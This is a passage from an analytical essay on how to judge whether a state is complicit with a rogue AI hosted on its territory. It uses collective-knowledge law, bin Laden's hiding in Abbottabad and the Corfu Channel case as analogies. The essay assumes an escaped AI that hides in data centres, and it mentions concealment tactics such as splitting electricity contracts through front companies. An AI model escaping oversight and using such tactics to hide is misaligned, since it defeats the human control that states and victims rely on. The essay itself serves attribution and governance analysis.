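Milanovic's test doesn't cover the two agencies, because no official knew both facts. American corporate law handles such cases with a doctrine called collective knowledge. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a law that required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that from one branch by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

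The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee had learned through their work. She added that the bank's knowledge was also the sum of what all its employees knew, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers of the charges it considered against them.

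The bank argued on appeal that this instruction let the jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge among their employees, and that a company can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee understood what all the information meant. The same reasoning could apply to governments, which divide up knowledge at least as much as banks do. If the doctrine applied to states, the host in the two-agencies case would count as knowing about the AI.

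But to convict the bank, the prosecution had to prove willfulness as well as knowledge. It could do so by showing that an employee had acted willfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. In judging indifference, the jury could consider how well the bank had informed its staff about the law and checked that they were following it. A state might not be indifferent in this sense if two of its agencies simply never thought to share what they knew.

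There was also good evidence that individual employees knew enough by themselves. A former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and had once chosen not to report him because he was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker. The case is therefore a poor guide to what a court would do if nobody in an organization had put the facts together.

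Milanovic opposes using the doctrine to establish complicity between states. He imagines that the CIA and the State Department have information suggesting that an ally will misuse American intelligence, but don't give all of it to the Department of Defense, which then shares the intelligence with the ally. The United States has all the facts, but no official has concluded that there is a risk and chosen to ignore it. Combining the facts isn't enough, because somebody has to analyse them before they amount to an assessment of risk. Milanovic thinks the doctrine in effect punishes negligence, a standard better suited to duties to prevent harm than to complicity. He notes that English law has no similar doctrine, and he cites older English cases that looked for the fault of a company's "directing mind", an approach closer to counting only what leaders know.

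### What it takes for a group to know something

Philosophers disagree about group knowledge in similar ways. On the simplest view, a group knows only what its members know, or what enough of the right members know. On this view, the two agencies don't know about the AI. But the view has trouble with staff turnover. Suppose the only official who knows about a rogue AI writes a clear memo, puts it in the file his successor will use, and retires. It seems odd to say that the ministry stopped knowing about the AI when he retired and will know again only when his successor reads the memo.

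A functional view handles this better. It holds that a group knows something if the information is stored where the group can use it to make decisions, much as a person can know a telephone number without thinking about it. The retired official's memo counts as knowledge, but two files that nobody has connected don't, because neither would lead anyone to the right building. A harder case is an automatic system that matches the files and sends an alert to an officer who is on holiday. The functional view might imply that the state knows about the AI, but critics could object that knowledge requires belief and that nobody yet believes the AI is there.

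Another view ties a group's beliefs to what its members jointly accept as the group's position. That would be a bad test for governments, because a cabinet whose members all privately knew about a rogue AI could agree to maintain that there wasn't one, and that lie would then count as the cabinet's belief.

The functional view and Milanovic's legal argument both suggest that the state in the two-agencies case doesn't know about the AI. But it may still be to blame. If an ordinary search would have connected the files, the state should have known, and a court could treat it as having constructive knowledge. Criticizing the state for failing to find out seems more accurate than saying it knew.

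Decision-makers may also have to ask other offices for information. Milanovic describes a 2019 judgment of the English Court of Appeal about licences to export weapons to Saudi Arabia. The responsible minister had chosen not to determine whether particular Saudi actions in Yemen had broken the laws of war. The court held that this was irrational, because many of the incidents could have been assessed and "at least the attempt had to be made". The ruling concerned English administrative law, but its reasoning would also apply to a minister who renews a data centre's licence without asking her own cyber agency about the tenant.

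It also matters whether somebody kept the two agencies apart on purpose. A minister is willfully blind if she suspects that the files would reveal a rogue AI and forbids the agencies to share them for that reason. She probably isn't if a privacy law has always prevented such sharing, though she might still have to look for a lawful way to check.

### When one state stands at several degrees

Since different offices can know different things, one host state can be at several degrees of complicity at once. In the secret-unit case, the unit is an active partner. If the defence minister notices the unit's strange electricity bills, suspects the reason and cancels an audit to avoid confirming it, she is willfully blind. The president, who has heard nothing and has no way of finding out, is in much the same position as the leader of a state that can't detect the AI. Some of the claims about Abbottabad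 likewise concern particular Pakistani officers rather than the whole government.

It would be clearer to report a degree of complicity for each office than to give this state a single label. Calling it "a partner" would wrongly suggest that the president had agreed to the arrangement, and calling it "ignorant" would hide that a state body is paying the AI's bills. It would also be clearer to report the state's legal responsibility separately. Here, the state would be responsible for the unit's help, whatever the president knew.

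Such a report should also separate how likely a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. Milanovic reproduces a scale that American intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts state their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their information. A foreign government's report on the secret unit might then look like this:

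| Office | Assessment | Likelihood | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence unit | Active partner | Very likely | High | Payment records and intercepted messages |
| Defence minister | Willfully blind | Roughly even chance (45–55%) | Low | One source's account of the cancelled audit |
| President | Doesn't know | Likely | Moderate | Messages in which the unit discusses how to hide the AI from her |

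Sometimes the evidence will show that somebody in the government must have known, but not who. The report can say so, since an accuser doesn't always have to identify the official. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, found that Russia had restricted the rights of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in order to suppress political pluralism, but it didn't identify the officials who had that purpose.

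The report should also give dates, because leaders' ignorance becomes less believable as incidents accumulate. A British parliamentary committee counted 232 cases between 2001 and 2010 in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated, or, in the committee's view, should have suspected it. Milanovic accepts that officials may not have recognized the risk in some of the early cases, but thinks this explanation became untenable once there was a pattern. The committee found it hard to understand how senior intelligence officials could have missed the pattern even in January and February 2002, given what the CIA, their own officers and the press had reported.

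A president who really doesn't know about the secret unit is no longer ignorant of it once another country shows her convincing evidence. If she then orders the unit to stop and does what she can to enforce the order, she is not the AI's partner, though the unit may still be. If she lets the payments continue, she becomes a partner too, because she commands the unit.

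## What Pakistan knew about bin Laden in Abbottabad

On 2 May 2011, US forces killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. People have argued ever since about who in the Pakistani state, if anyone, knew he was there. They agree on most of the facts about how he lived, but their explanations range from active partnership to something close to an inability to find him.

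### Nine years in hiding

Bin Laden escaped the American bombing of Tora Bora in Afghanistan in late 2001 and spent about nine years in Pakistan. A Pakistani inquiry, the Abbottabad Commission, listed six places where he had lived: South Waziristan, Bajaur, Peshawar, Swat, Haripur and Abbottabad. It thought there might have been others, according to KVNF's *Pakistan Collective Failure Allowed Bin Laden to Hide* (2013). Brookings' *Pakistan's Osama bin Laden Report* says he spent two years in Haripur while his helpers built him a house in Abbottabad, which he moved into in August 2005.

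The house stood less than a mile from Pakistan's leading military academy. It had three storeys, an 18-foot wall topped with barbed wire, and no phone or internet connection. Screens and inner walls kept people from seeing in. Bin Laden lived there with three of his wives, eight of his children and five of his grandchildren.

*Bin Laden's life on the run* (Bergen, 2013) describes some of the household's methods for staying hidden, which the Commission uncovered. Bin Laden shaved off his beard when he travelled, and he wore a cowboy hat in the yard to avoid being recognized by neighbours or satellites. After March 2003 he met no al-Qaeda members in person except his two bodyguards, who made their phone calls from public booths at least an hour's drive away. When one of his wives gave birth in hospital, staff were told that she was deaf and dumb, so they asked her no questions. The bodyguards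 also installed four gas and four electricity meters so that no single bill would look too large. A rogue AI's front company could split its electricity contracts in the same way, so utility records may reveal less than they seem to.

Bin Laden and his couriers still took some risks. Police in Swat stopped his car for speeding in 2002 or 2003 but did not recognize him, according to Graphic Online's *Pakistan 'incompetent' on Bin Laden*. Tankel (2013), in *Unpacking the Abbotabad Commission Report*, notes that the couriers bought the Abbottabad property with fake identity cards, never paid tax on it, added a third floor without permission and burned their rubbish. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a former al-Qaeda number three, had also lived in the town, and Umar Patek, an Indonesian militant, was arrested near bin Laden's house shortly before the raid.

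### Pakistan's own inquiry

Pakistan's parliament called for an inquiry within two weeks of the raid. Javed Iqbal, a Supreme Court judge, headed the Commission, and the other members were a retired police chief, a former diplomat and a retired general. They conducted 201 interviews, including with bin Laden's widows and senior intelligence officers. The government kept their 336-page report secret until Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in July 2013. According to the analyst Michael Kugelman in DW's *The bin Laden report* (2013), the foreign ministry then confirmed that the copy was authentic.

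The Commission found "culpable negligence and incompetence at almost all levels of government". According to The Century Foundation's *Killing Bin Laden*, it also found that nobody in the government had ever systematically checked or even discussed the frequent claims that bin Laden was in Pakistan. The Commission could hardly believe that neighbours, police and intelligence officers had all missed such a strange house for nearly six years.

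The Commission was most critical of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's military intelligence agency. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the Commission thought the ISI had stopped tracking bin Laden too early, because the Americans seemed to be losing interest. Tankel dates this to about 2005, when the United States stopped sending the ISI intelligence about him. The Commission recognized in hindsight that the Americans may instead have stopped trusting the ISI. It also asked why the ISI hadn't continued the search alone, and never got an adequate answer. The ISI had meanwhile taken over counterterrorism from the police and civilian agencies, so they weren't looking for him either.

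The Commission was much less definite about complicity. Newsweek Pakistan reports that the Commission found no evidence for the allegations but wouldn't rule out "plausibly deniable" support from current or former officials. It suspected that rogue intelligence officers or retired soldiers might have helped bin Laden, which the head of military intelligence denied. An unnamed senior official told The Express Tribune (2013) that the findings made it clear that bin Laden had no institutional support in Pakistan, but the Commission said only that it had found no evidence of such support.

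Tankel considers the report generally evidence-based and unusually self-critical, and it accuses the army and the ISI of astonishing incompetence, which would be unlikely in a whitewash. But the commissioners depended on testimony from people who had strong reasons to deny knowing anything. One commissioner, a retired general, had also made up his mind early. Zenko reports in *Osama Bin Laden* that in the first month of hearings the general told an interviewer he was certain that no Pakistani government, army or intelligence organization would have sheltered bin Laden. Iqbal publicly corrected him, saying that nobody had been exonerated.

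A bigger problem is that the ISI barely investigated after the raid. According to Dawn, it didn't try to find the addresses where bin Laden had lived before Abbottabad, and it didn't follow up leads from the people it interrogated. The Commission's failure to find evidence of complicity therefore means less, because the agency best placed to find it barely looked. Newsline also reports that every copy of the leaked text that Al Jazeera obtained was missing page 197, which contains part of the testimony of Lieutenant General Ahmed Shuja Pasha, the ISI's director at the time of the raid. Pasha is the official most often accused in later accounts of knowing that bin Laden was there.

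Tankel explains how so many people could have missed the house without a conspiracy. Fewer than 10% of Pakistanis pay taxes, and fake identity cards and electricity fraud are common, so most of what looks suspicious now would have seemed ordinary then. Civilian officials also knew that the ISI supported some militants and cracked down on others, and many did nothing for fear of retaliation. A policeman who noticed an 18-foot wall near the academy might reasonably have guessed that the house was the army's business and left it alone. Local inspectors could make the same guess about a secretive data centre.

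### Gall's claim that the intelligence chief knew

Carlotta Gall covered Afghanistan and Pakistan for the New York Times from 2001 to 2013. In March 2014 she made two claims that went well beyond the Commission's findings.

Gall's first claim was that the United States had direct evidence that Pasha knew bin Laden was in Abbottabad. In her account, quoted by NDTV, a Pakistani official told her this soon after the raid, and he had heard it from a senior American official. She guessed that the Americans had intercepted a phone call that Pasha made, or one about him, in the days after the raid. This evidence is thin, because she names neither official, never saw the evidence herself, and only guessed that there was an intercept. A call made after the raid also might not show that Pasha knew beforehand, since by then he knew about the house either way.

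The second claim was that the ISI had a special desk for bin Laden, run by an officer who reported to no superior, though Gall heard that the top military commanders knew about it. She told the journalist Isaac Chotiner that the desk's job was to hide bin Laden and talk to him, and that she had only one source, whom she found very convincing. According to an extract on Longreads, two former senior American officials said that this was consistent with their own conclusions. But those conclusions could have rested on suspicion alone, and Gall told Chotiner that none of the officials would say precisely what they knew.

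One would expect a single source whether the desk existed or the story was a rumour, because very few people would have known about a real desk and there would be few documents.

The journalist Peter Bergen had spent about a year reporting for a book on the hunt for bin Laden. In his reply to Gall, Bergen (2014) said he was convinced there was no evidence that anyone in the Pakistani government, army or intelligence agencies had knowingly sheltered bin Laden. Senior Pakistani officials had denied it to him, as one would expect, but so had dozens of American officials, many of whom deeply distrusted Pakistan. The American officials included Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, and Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

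Bergen also points out that the White House considered a joint raid with Pakistan before rejecting it for fear of leaks, a debate he says would have been pointless if the Pakistanis already knew where bin Laden was. This shows only that the Americans believed Pakistan didn't know, and they might have been wrong. He then asks why Washington would have covered up Pakistani guilt when relations were already at their worst. Gall has a partial answer. An American official told her after the raid that they were all "walking on eggshells" to repair the relationship. That could explain public silence, but it is harder to believe that dozens of officials, many of them hostile to Pakistan, all told a reporter the same lie.

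Bergen also describes how well bin Laden hid, even from people in his own compound. The wife of one of his bodyguards didn't know who the tall stranger was. When a bodyguard's young daughter recognized him on television, her father banned television and kept his family away from bin Laden's. This is a good argument against the idea that his presence was an open secret, but one or two officers could still have been in on it, since the household could have hidden their involvement too.

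Bergen reports one piece of evidence against his view. Four current and former American intelligence and military officials told him that some unreleased documents from the house could point to official Pakistani collusion. He asked the White House to publish anything relevant.

### Hersh's prisoner

Seymour Hersh, an American investigative reporter, told a very different story in *The Killing of Osama bin Laden*, published in the London Review of Books in May 2015. In his account, the ISI caught bin Laden in 2006 by paying local tribesmen to betray him, and held him prisoner in Abbottabad. Hersh wrote that Saudi Arabia paid for bin Laden's upkeep, that an army doctor moved in nearby to treat him, and that the ISI used him as leverage by letting al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders know that if they acted against its interests, it would hand him to the Americans.

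Hersh says the secret came out in August 2010, when a former Pakistani intelligence officer told the CIA where bin Laden was in return for a reward. By his account, the Americans then used threats and the promise of military aid to get Pasha and General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, the army chief, to help with the raid. The generals kept Pakistan's air defences quiet, and the ISI's guards left when they heard the helicopters. Hersh says all sides had agreed to say later that a drone had killed bin Laden in the mountains, but President Obama announced the raid at once.

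Hersh's main source was a retired senior American intelligence official. He also cites two consultants to the US Special Operations Command and a Pakistani close to the ISI's leadership. He doesn't name any of these four. His best-known named source is Asad Durrani, who headed the ISI in the early 1990s. Durrani had told Al Jazeera that the ISI's senior officers quite possibly didn't know where bin Laden was, but more probably did and were waiting for the right moment to trade him. Durrani told Hersh that the new story essentially matched what he had heard from former colleagues. He had left the job long before bin Laden reached Abbottabad, so his information was secondhand.

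Hersh's story doesn't fit the other evidence well. He says bin Laden lived in the Hindu Kush until 2006, but the Commission, which interviewed bin Laden's widows, put him in Haripur and then, from 2005, in Abbottabad. Hersh acknowledges that other reports placed bin Laden elsewhere in Pakistan in those years. He also mentions that the army doctor testified to the Commission that he did not know who lived in the compound.

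Husain Haqqani, who was Pakistan's ambassador in Washington at the time, thinks parts of the story border on fantasy. In *What Pakistan Knew About the Bin Laden Raid*, he asks why the generals would have helped the Americans and then let the world call them incompetent or worse. He argues that they would have demanded some of the credit if they had cooperated, and that the United States could have gained a lot of leverage by publicly accusing them if it had caught them hiding bin Laden. Instead, Haqqani saw two worried generals trying to avoid punishment. His instructions were to make sure that nobody in Washington blamed Pakistan. Pasha later brought Panetta a list of the CIA's own failures to show that intelligence services sometimes miss the obvious.

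Haqqani has some credibility because he has no obvious reason to protect Kayani and Pasha, who later forced him to resign. But he only saw how they behaved toward him and in official meetings. If they were keeping a secret this large, they would surely have kept it from an ambassador they didn't trust.

Hersh's claim that a Pakistani officer sold information to the CIA may be true even if the rest of his story is false, and Haqqani finds it plausible. According to Democracy Now!'s *Seymour Hersh Details Explosive Story*, NBC News reported that intelligence sources had confirmed such a tip, and that the Pakistani government had known all along where bin Laden was. NBC later amended its report to say that the officer's information hadn't led to bin Laden. Pakistani officials have also told Haqqani that the officer only helped the CIA on the ground in Abbottabad, after the agency had found the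 house by other means.

If an officer did give the CIA bin Laden's address, somebody with a background in Pakistani intelligence knew it before the raid. That would be strong evidence against the view that nobody knew. It wouldn't show that his agency knew, because he might have found out by himself or after he left. He may have gone to the Americans instead of his own superiors because he thought the ISI already knew, or because he wanted the $25 million reward.

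Gall's and Hersh's accounts conflict too much to confirm each other. Both say that the ISI had bin Laden, but Gall says it hid him and talked to him, while Hersh says it held him prisoner. Gall also relies on letters from the house, whereas Hersh's main source calls the supposed haul of documents a hoax. In On the Media's *Nagging Questions About Bin Laden Raid*, Gall said that some of Hersh's claims were incredible in both senses of the word. She does believe the informant existed, and Gall (2015) adds a detail that could support Hersh's account. Local police told her that they could have reached the house within minutes on the night of the raid, but that army commanders ordered them to stand down. Soldiers with barracks nearby seem to have arrived only after the Americans had left. The army may have been clearing the way for the raid, or it may have wanted to handle an unexplained helicopter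 crash itself and responded slowly.

### The generals' surprise

American officials have often cited the shock of Pakistan's leaders as evidence that they didn't know bin Laden was in Abbottabad. Bergen reports that the leaders were so bewildered on the night of the raid that Cameron Munter, the US ambassador in Islamabad, and the officials monitoring communications in Pakistan thought it obvious that they hadn't known.

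Shock alone doesn't prove much, because a general who had been hiding bin Laden would also have been shocked when American helicopters landed near his military academy. What the generals said matters more, especially if they thought nobody was listening, because feigning surprise in every private conversation on a night of confusion is much harder than feigning it to an ambassador. If the monitoring was as good as Bergen's sources suggest, it is probably the best evidence that Kayani and Pasha didn't know. But the Americans haven't published the intercepts, so the public has to trust their summary. Gall's guess about an incriminating phone call has the same problem, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

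The intercepts also provide little evidence about whether lower-ranking officials knew. If an ISI major had been bringing bin Laden his medicine, for example, he would have had no reason to phone the army chief that night.

### Lower-ranking officers

Many American officials came to believe that Pakistan's leaders didn't know but somebody below them did. Clinton said there was no reason to believe that anyone at the highest levels of the government knew, but that Pakistani officials had told the Americans that "somebody somewhere" was giving bin Laden some kind of support. Panetta has said that he suspected lower-ranking officers, though he had no direct proof. Three months after the raid, Zenko reported that US officials overwhelmingly believed that Pakistani government employees at some level were well aware of bin Laden's presence.

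This is hard to reconcile with Bergen's account, which lists Clinton and Panetta among the officials who told him that the Pakistanis had no idea bin Laden was there. Most likely, they were talking about Pakistan's leaders. If so, their statements are good evidence against the claims about Pasha, but they don't support Bergen's stronger conclusion that there is no reason to suspect anyone.

The evidence that a lower-ranking official helped bin Laden is mostly circumstantial. Phone numbers found in the house suggest that his courier was in touch with Harkat ul Mujahideen, a militant group that the ISI created in the 1980s to fight India. The group's leader lived openly in a suburb of Islamabad, according to Brookings. The Commission also concluded that the courier's circle depended on a wider community of Pakistani jihadis, and urged the government to find out whether that community included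 ISI personnel.

None of this shows that any officer knew about bin Laden. The militants might have helped the courier without telling their contacts in the ISI, or without knowing whom they were helping. Pakistan would then have been what Byman calls a passive sponsor of Harkat, without knowing that Harkat was helping bin Laden. A government could end up in the same position with a rogue AI if it tolerated a criminal hosting company and never asked who the company's customers were.

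Haqqani said on CNN on the day of the raid that somebody in Pakistan had obviously protected bin Laden, and that the question was whether the support came from the state or from society. He writes that he never got an answer. Steve Coll, an American journalist who wrote *Directorate S* (2018), a history of the ISI and the CIA, also found no authoritative evidence of official complicity, but thought a small, closed-off group within the ISI could have been involved.

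This middle position may well be right, but it is very hard to test, because almost any evidence that the leaders were innocent is compatible with a secret helper below them. People who hold it should be able to say what would change their minds. A thorough ISI investigation that traced everyone who had dealt with the couriers might have done so, but the ISI never carried one out.

### The captured letters

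Almost every claim that a Pakistani official knew bin Laden was in Abbottabad comes from an anonymous source. The papers that American troops took from his house are a different kind of evidence, because al-Qaeda's leaders wrote them for each other before anyone was arguing about what Pakistan knew. If the ISI had been sheltering bin Laden, he or his deputies might have mentioned it in them.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published 175 pages of translated documents in May 2012. Its researchers found no explicit reference in them to support from any Pakistani institution. Nelly Lahoud, one of the researchers, later worked through thousands of pages of the captured papers for her book *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022). She found no sign that Pakistan had sheltered bin Laden and concluded that al-Qaeda's leaders were hiding from the Pakistani authorities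 as well as from the Americans.

Gall draws the opposite conclusion from some of the correspondence. She told Chotiner that bin Laden exchanged letters with Mullah Omar, the leader of the Afghan Taliban, and with Hafiz Saeed, the head of a Pakistani extremist group. Both men were close to the ISI, and she thinks it inconceivable that the agency didn't know about the letters. She may be right, but the letters needn't have revealed where bin Laden lived. When Chotiner asked whether bin Laden was telling these people where he was, she answered that his courier used to carry messages to Peshawar on flash drives. If anything, this suggests bin Laden was keeping his correspondents away from his house.

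The letters are strongest as evidence against Hersh's account. It is hard to see how a prisoner under constant ISI guard could have kept up a secret correspondence with his organization, or why he would never have mentioned his captors. Hersh's source disputes the authenticity of the West Point documents, arguing that the CIA would never publish real intelligence. That is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of forgery. Forgery also seems less likely because a forger would have had to produce a very large amount of routine material.

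The letters also count against Gall's claim of a special desk, though less heavily, since people getting secret help from a spy agency may avoid writing about it. They count very little against the possibility that a single officer protected bin Laden, because bin Laden might not have known about him if the officer dealt only with the courier or diverted the police. The American government also chose which papers to release, and Bergen's four officials thought some of the unpublished ones might be incriminating.

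The letters can't show whether Pakistani officials were willfully blind. If an official in Islamabad had decided not to look into a report about bin Laden, nobody in the house in Abbottabad would have known.

### The accounts and the four degrees

The table places each account on the degrees of complicity, treating bin Laden as the counterpart of a rogue AI.

| Account | Who knew | Main evidence | Degree |
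|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh's prisoner | Kayani, Pasha and the ISI's guards | Unnamed American and Pakistani sources, and Durrani's hearsay | Closest to active partnership |
| Gall's special desk | The officer in charge and the top commanders | One unnamed insider | Active partnership |
| Gall's claim about Pasha | Pasha | An unnamed Pakistani who was repeating an unnamed American | Toleration at least |
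| Clinton and Panetta | Unidentified people below the leadership | Circumstantial evidence and remarks by Pakistani officials | Active partnership or toleration by individuals |
| The Commission | Nobody it could identify | Over 200 witnesses and official records | Negligence, with complicity not excluded |
| Bergen | Nobody, as far as the evidence shows | Named American officials, and the secrecy inside the house | Inability or negligence |

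Hersh's account is hard to place on the scale because it describes bin Laden as the ISI's captive rather than its partner. He says the ISI fed, housed and hid bin Laden and got something valuable in return, which looks like active partnership to any country hunting him. If a government secretly captured an escaped AI and kept it on a sealed machine as a bargaining chip, the AI would arguably no longer be rogue, because the government would control it. The government would still be seriously at fault if it told the AI's victims that it had never seen the AI.

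The middle position is that individuals helped or tolerated bin Laden. An ISI colonel who paid the household's bills would have been an active partner, while one who recognized the courier and kept quiet would have been tolerating bin Laden. Pakistan might have had to answer for the colonel's help, but that wouldn't mean its government had chosen to shelter bin Laden.

The Commission mostly described negligence, which could support a finding that Pakistan should have known bin Laden was in Abbottabad. It didn't mainly find inability, because the ISI was the best-resourced agency in the country and had found senior militants before. But an honest Pakistani search might also have failed, since the CIA was searching with far more money and didn't trace the courier to Abbottabad until 2010.

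Willful blindness fits much of the evidence, though nobody in the main dispute argues for it directly. The ISI stopped looking for bin Laden in about 2005, and nobody checked the reports that he was in the country. The Commission thought the failure to investigate Patek's other links was "more than mere negligence". Officials also had motives for not looking. Tankel describes a belief among them that militants who were left alone would leave Pakistan alone, and one witness told the Commission that having militants' families in Abbottabad made attacks on the town less likely. Bin Laden was also mainly an American concern, so finding him would have caused trouble for Pakistan and mostly benefited the United States.

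The public record doesn't establish whether Pakistan's leaders suspected that bin Laden was in the country. President Pervez Musharraf said in 2006 that he was in the Afghan province of Kunar, and Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani said in 2009 that he didn't think bin Laden was in Pakistan. If they believed this, they were badly wrong but not willfully blind. If they privately thought he was probably somewhere in Pakistan and were happy for the search to lapse, they came close to willful blindness, even without knowing about the house in Abbottabad.

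### Facts that fit more than one account

Much of the evidence people cite most confidently does little to distinguish between the accounts. The next table shows how each account might explain it.

| Fact | If officers sheltered him | If officials avoided finding out | If nobody suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house was close to the academy | Officers could watch and protect him there | Police took it for army business and didn't ask | Nobody expected him to hide there |
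| The ISI stopped searching in about 2005 | It already had him | It preferred not to find him | It thought the Americans had lost interest |
| Nobody investigated the fake papers and unpaid taxes | Someone told local officials to leave the house alone | Officials feared what they might find | Such things were common |
| The ISI barely investigated after the raid | It was hiding its own role | It didn't want to learn who had helped him | It was embarrassed and badly run |
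| The generals were shocked by the raid | They hadn't expected the Americans to find him | They learned that what they had avoided asking about was true | They had no idea he was there |
| The published letters mention no official help | The helpers kept it off paper or hidden from him | There was no help to mention | There was no help to mention |

The academy's closeness to bin Laden's house doesn't settle whether officers knew he was there, though many people think he could hardly have lived so near so many of them without their knowing. Cadets and their instructors don't search the neighbourhood, and the distance is the same in every account of what Pakistan knew, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Proof that the army routinely checked who lived near the academy and had skipped this house would be stronger evidence.

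The search for bin Laden that lapsed in about 2005 could be more revealing, because people in the ISI must have either decided to end it or let it fade. The timing looks suspicious because he moved into the house that August, but the search may have lapsed because American intelligence stopped coming in at about the same time. If the ISI's internal messages from that year ever became public, they might show whether its officers thought he was in Afghanistan, suspected that he was in Pakistan and preferred to leave him there, or knew exactly where he was.

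## How far evidence can separate the four degrees

Much of the Abbottabad evidence fits several accounts because the degrees of complicity differ more in what officials know than in what they do. A government that tolerates a rogue AI, one that avoids confirming its suspicions and one that can't detect the AI may all do nothing. Byman (2008) describes the same problem with terrorism in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*. A government that merely lets a group operate can claim ignorance or incapacity, so it can be hard to tell Yemen, which he thinks chose not to act, from Jordan, where terrorist cells operated despite a fierce campaign against them.

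How a government handles similar threats is useful evidence. Yemen cracked down on terrorists who opposed its own government and was more tolerant of those operating abroad, which suggests that it didn't simply lack the means. By analogy, one should be suspicious of a host that quickly finds any rogue AI that attacks its own banks but never finds one that attacks foreigners.

The host also controls most of the evidence. It employs the officials who might have known, keeps the police files and decides who may enter the data centre. If its policy is meant to be deniable, the people running it will avoid writing things down, so a lack of incriminating documents is only weak evidence of innocence.

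Helping tends to leave more evidence than doing nothing. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) describes a trade-off for states that use private hackers: more support makes the hackers more effective, but also makes them easier to link to the state. If the hackers are already skilled and share the government's aims, the state only has to refrain from prosecuting or extraditing them, and can plausibly claim that it can't find them. A very capable AI would also need little help, so its partners might be the hardest to catch.

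### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The leading judgment on proving what a state knew is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, four British warships were sailing through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu when the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters. Another destroyer, the *Volage*, struck a second mine while towing it. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. The Royal Navy had checked the channel and found it clear in early 1945, but three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines there.

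Britain made three claims. The most serious was that Albania had laid the mines itself, but Britain offered no evidence for this, and Albania had no navy. The second was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers, which left port about four days before the explosions and returned a few days after. Britain added that Yugoslavia was Albania's close ally and the only neighbouring country with mines of that type.

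The Court found this insufficient. It said that so grave a charge "would require a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and that an alliance doesn't show that the allies took part in a crime. The Court never established who laid the mines.

Britain's third claim was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove this or shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state in that position can't answer a request for an explanation just by saying it knows nothing, and may have to give some account of what it did to find out. A state's exclusive control over its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

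Two sets of facts persuaded the Court, the first being Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely since at least May 1946, when its coastal guns fired towards two British cruisers. Just before the explosions, its lookouts were under orders to report every movement. After the British sweep, Albania protested to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about the minefield, although laying mines in its waters without its permission would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also set up no inquiry into the explosions, whereas Greece did so immediately.

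The second set of facts concerned what the lookouts could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area. In January 1949 the experts ran a test on a moonless night with a small, low, blacked-out motor ship. Observers at one of the lookout posts heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see it from about 570 to 1,900 metres away. The experts concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch in normal weather must have noticed the minelaying.

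The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. A lookout had reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, so Albania had time to warn them but did nothing. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

Judge Zoričić thought the same facts proved very little. Albania had a new government with no experience of international practice, so its odd behaviour might mean nothing. Nobody knew on which night the minelaying took place or what the weather was like. On his reading of the experts, only a lookout at Denta Point would necessarily have seen it, and there was no proof that one was there. Lookouts elsewhere might have seen ships pass without realizing they were going to lay mines. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov (translation)* also denied that anyone had proved that the coastguards saw or heard the operation.

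In another dissent, *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha (translation)*, the judge objected that Britain had first used both sets of facts, along with others, to argue for connivance, which the Court had dismissed as conjecture. His objection isn't decisive, because a fact can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. The night test, for example, shows that Albanians would probably have seen the ships, but it gives almost no indication of whether their government had invited them.

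*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, agrees that the inferences that proved knowledge would not have proved complicity. It argues that this difference in admissible evidence in practice shifted the burden of proof, despite what the Court said. That seems right, because once the experts had reported, Albania would have lost unless it could explain how its lookouts had missed the minelayers.

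The Court found that Albania knew, but did not decide whether it had helped. The same finding about a state hosting a rogue AI would rule out inability and willful blindness, but would not distinguish toleration from active partnership.

Albania lost partly because it had kept such a careful watch. Awkwardly, this implies that it would be harder to prove a host knew what was in its data centres if it had never inspected them, though the host might still be in breach of its duty of due diligence.

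### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

The judges in *Corfu Channel* weighed several facts together without using numbers. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, does this explicitly. One starts with a probability for each possible explanation. When a new fact comes in, one estimates its likelihood under each explanation, meaning the chance of seeing that fact if the explanation were true. The rule is then:

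new probability = (starting probability × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of these products over all the explanations)

Suppose a foreign government discovers that a rogue AI has been running for three years in a data centre whose staff the host state's security service vets. Before taking this discovery into account, the government's analysts put the chance that the host is an active partner at 10%, that it is tolerating the AI at 20%, that it is willfully blind at 30%, and that it is unable to detect the AI at 40%. All numbers in this example and its variations are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

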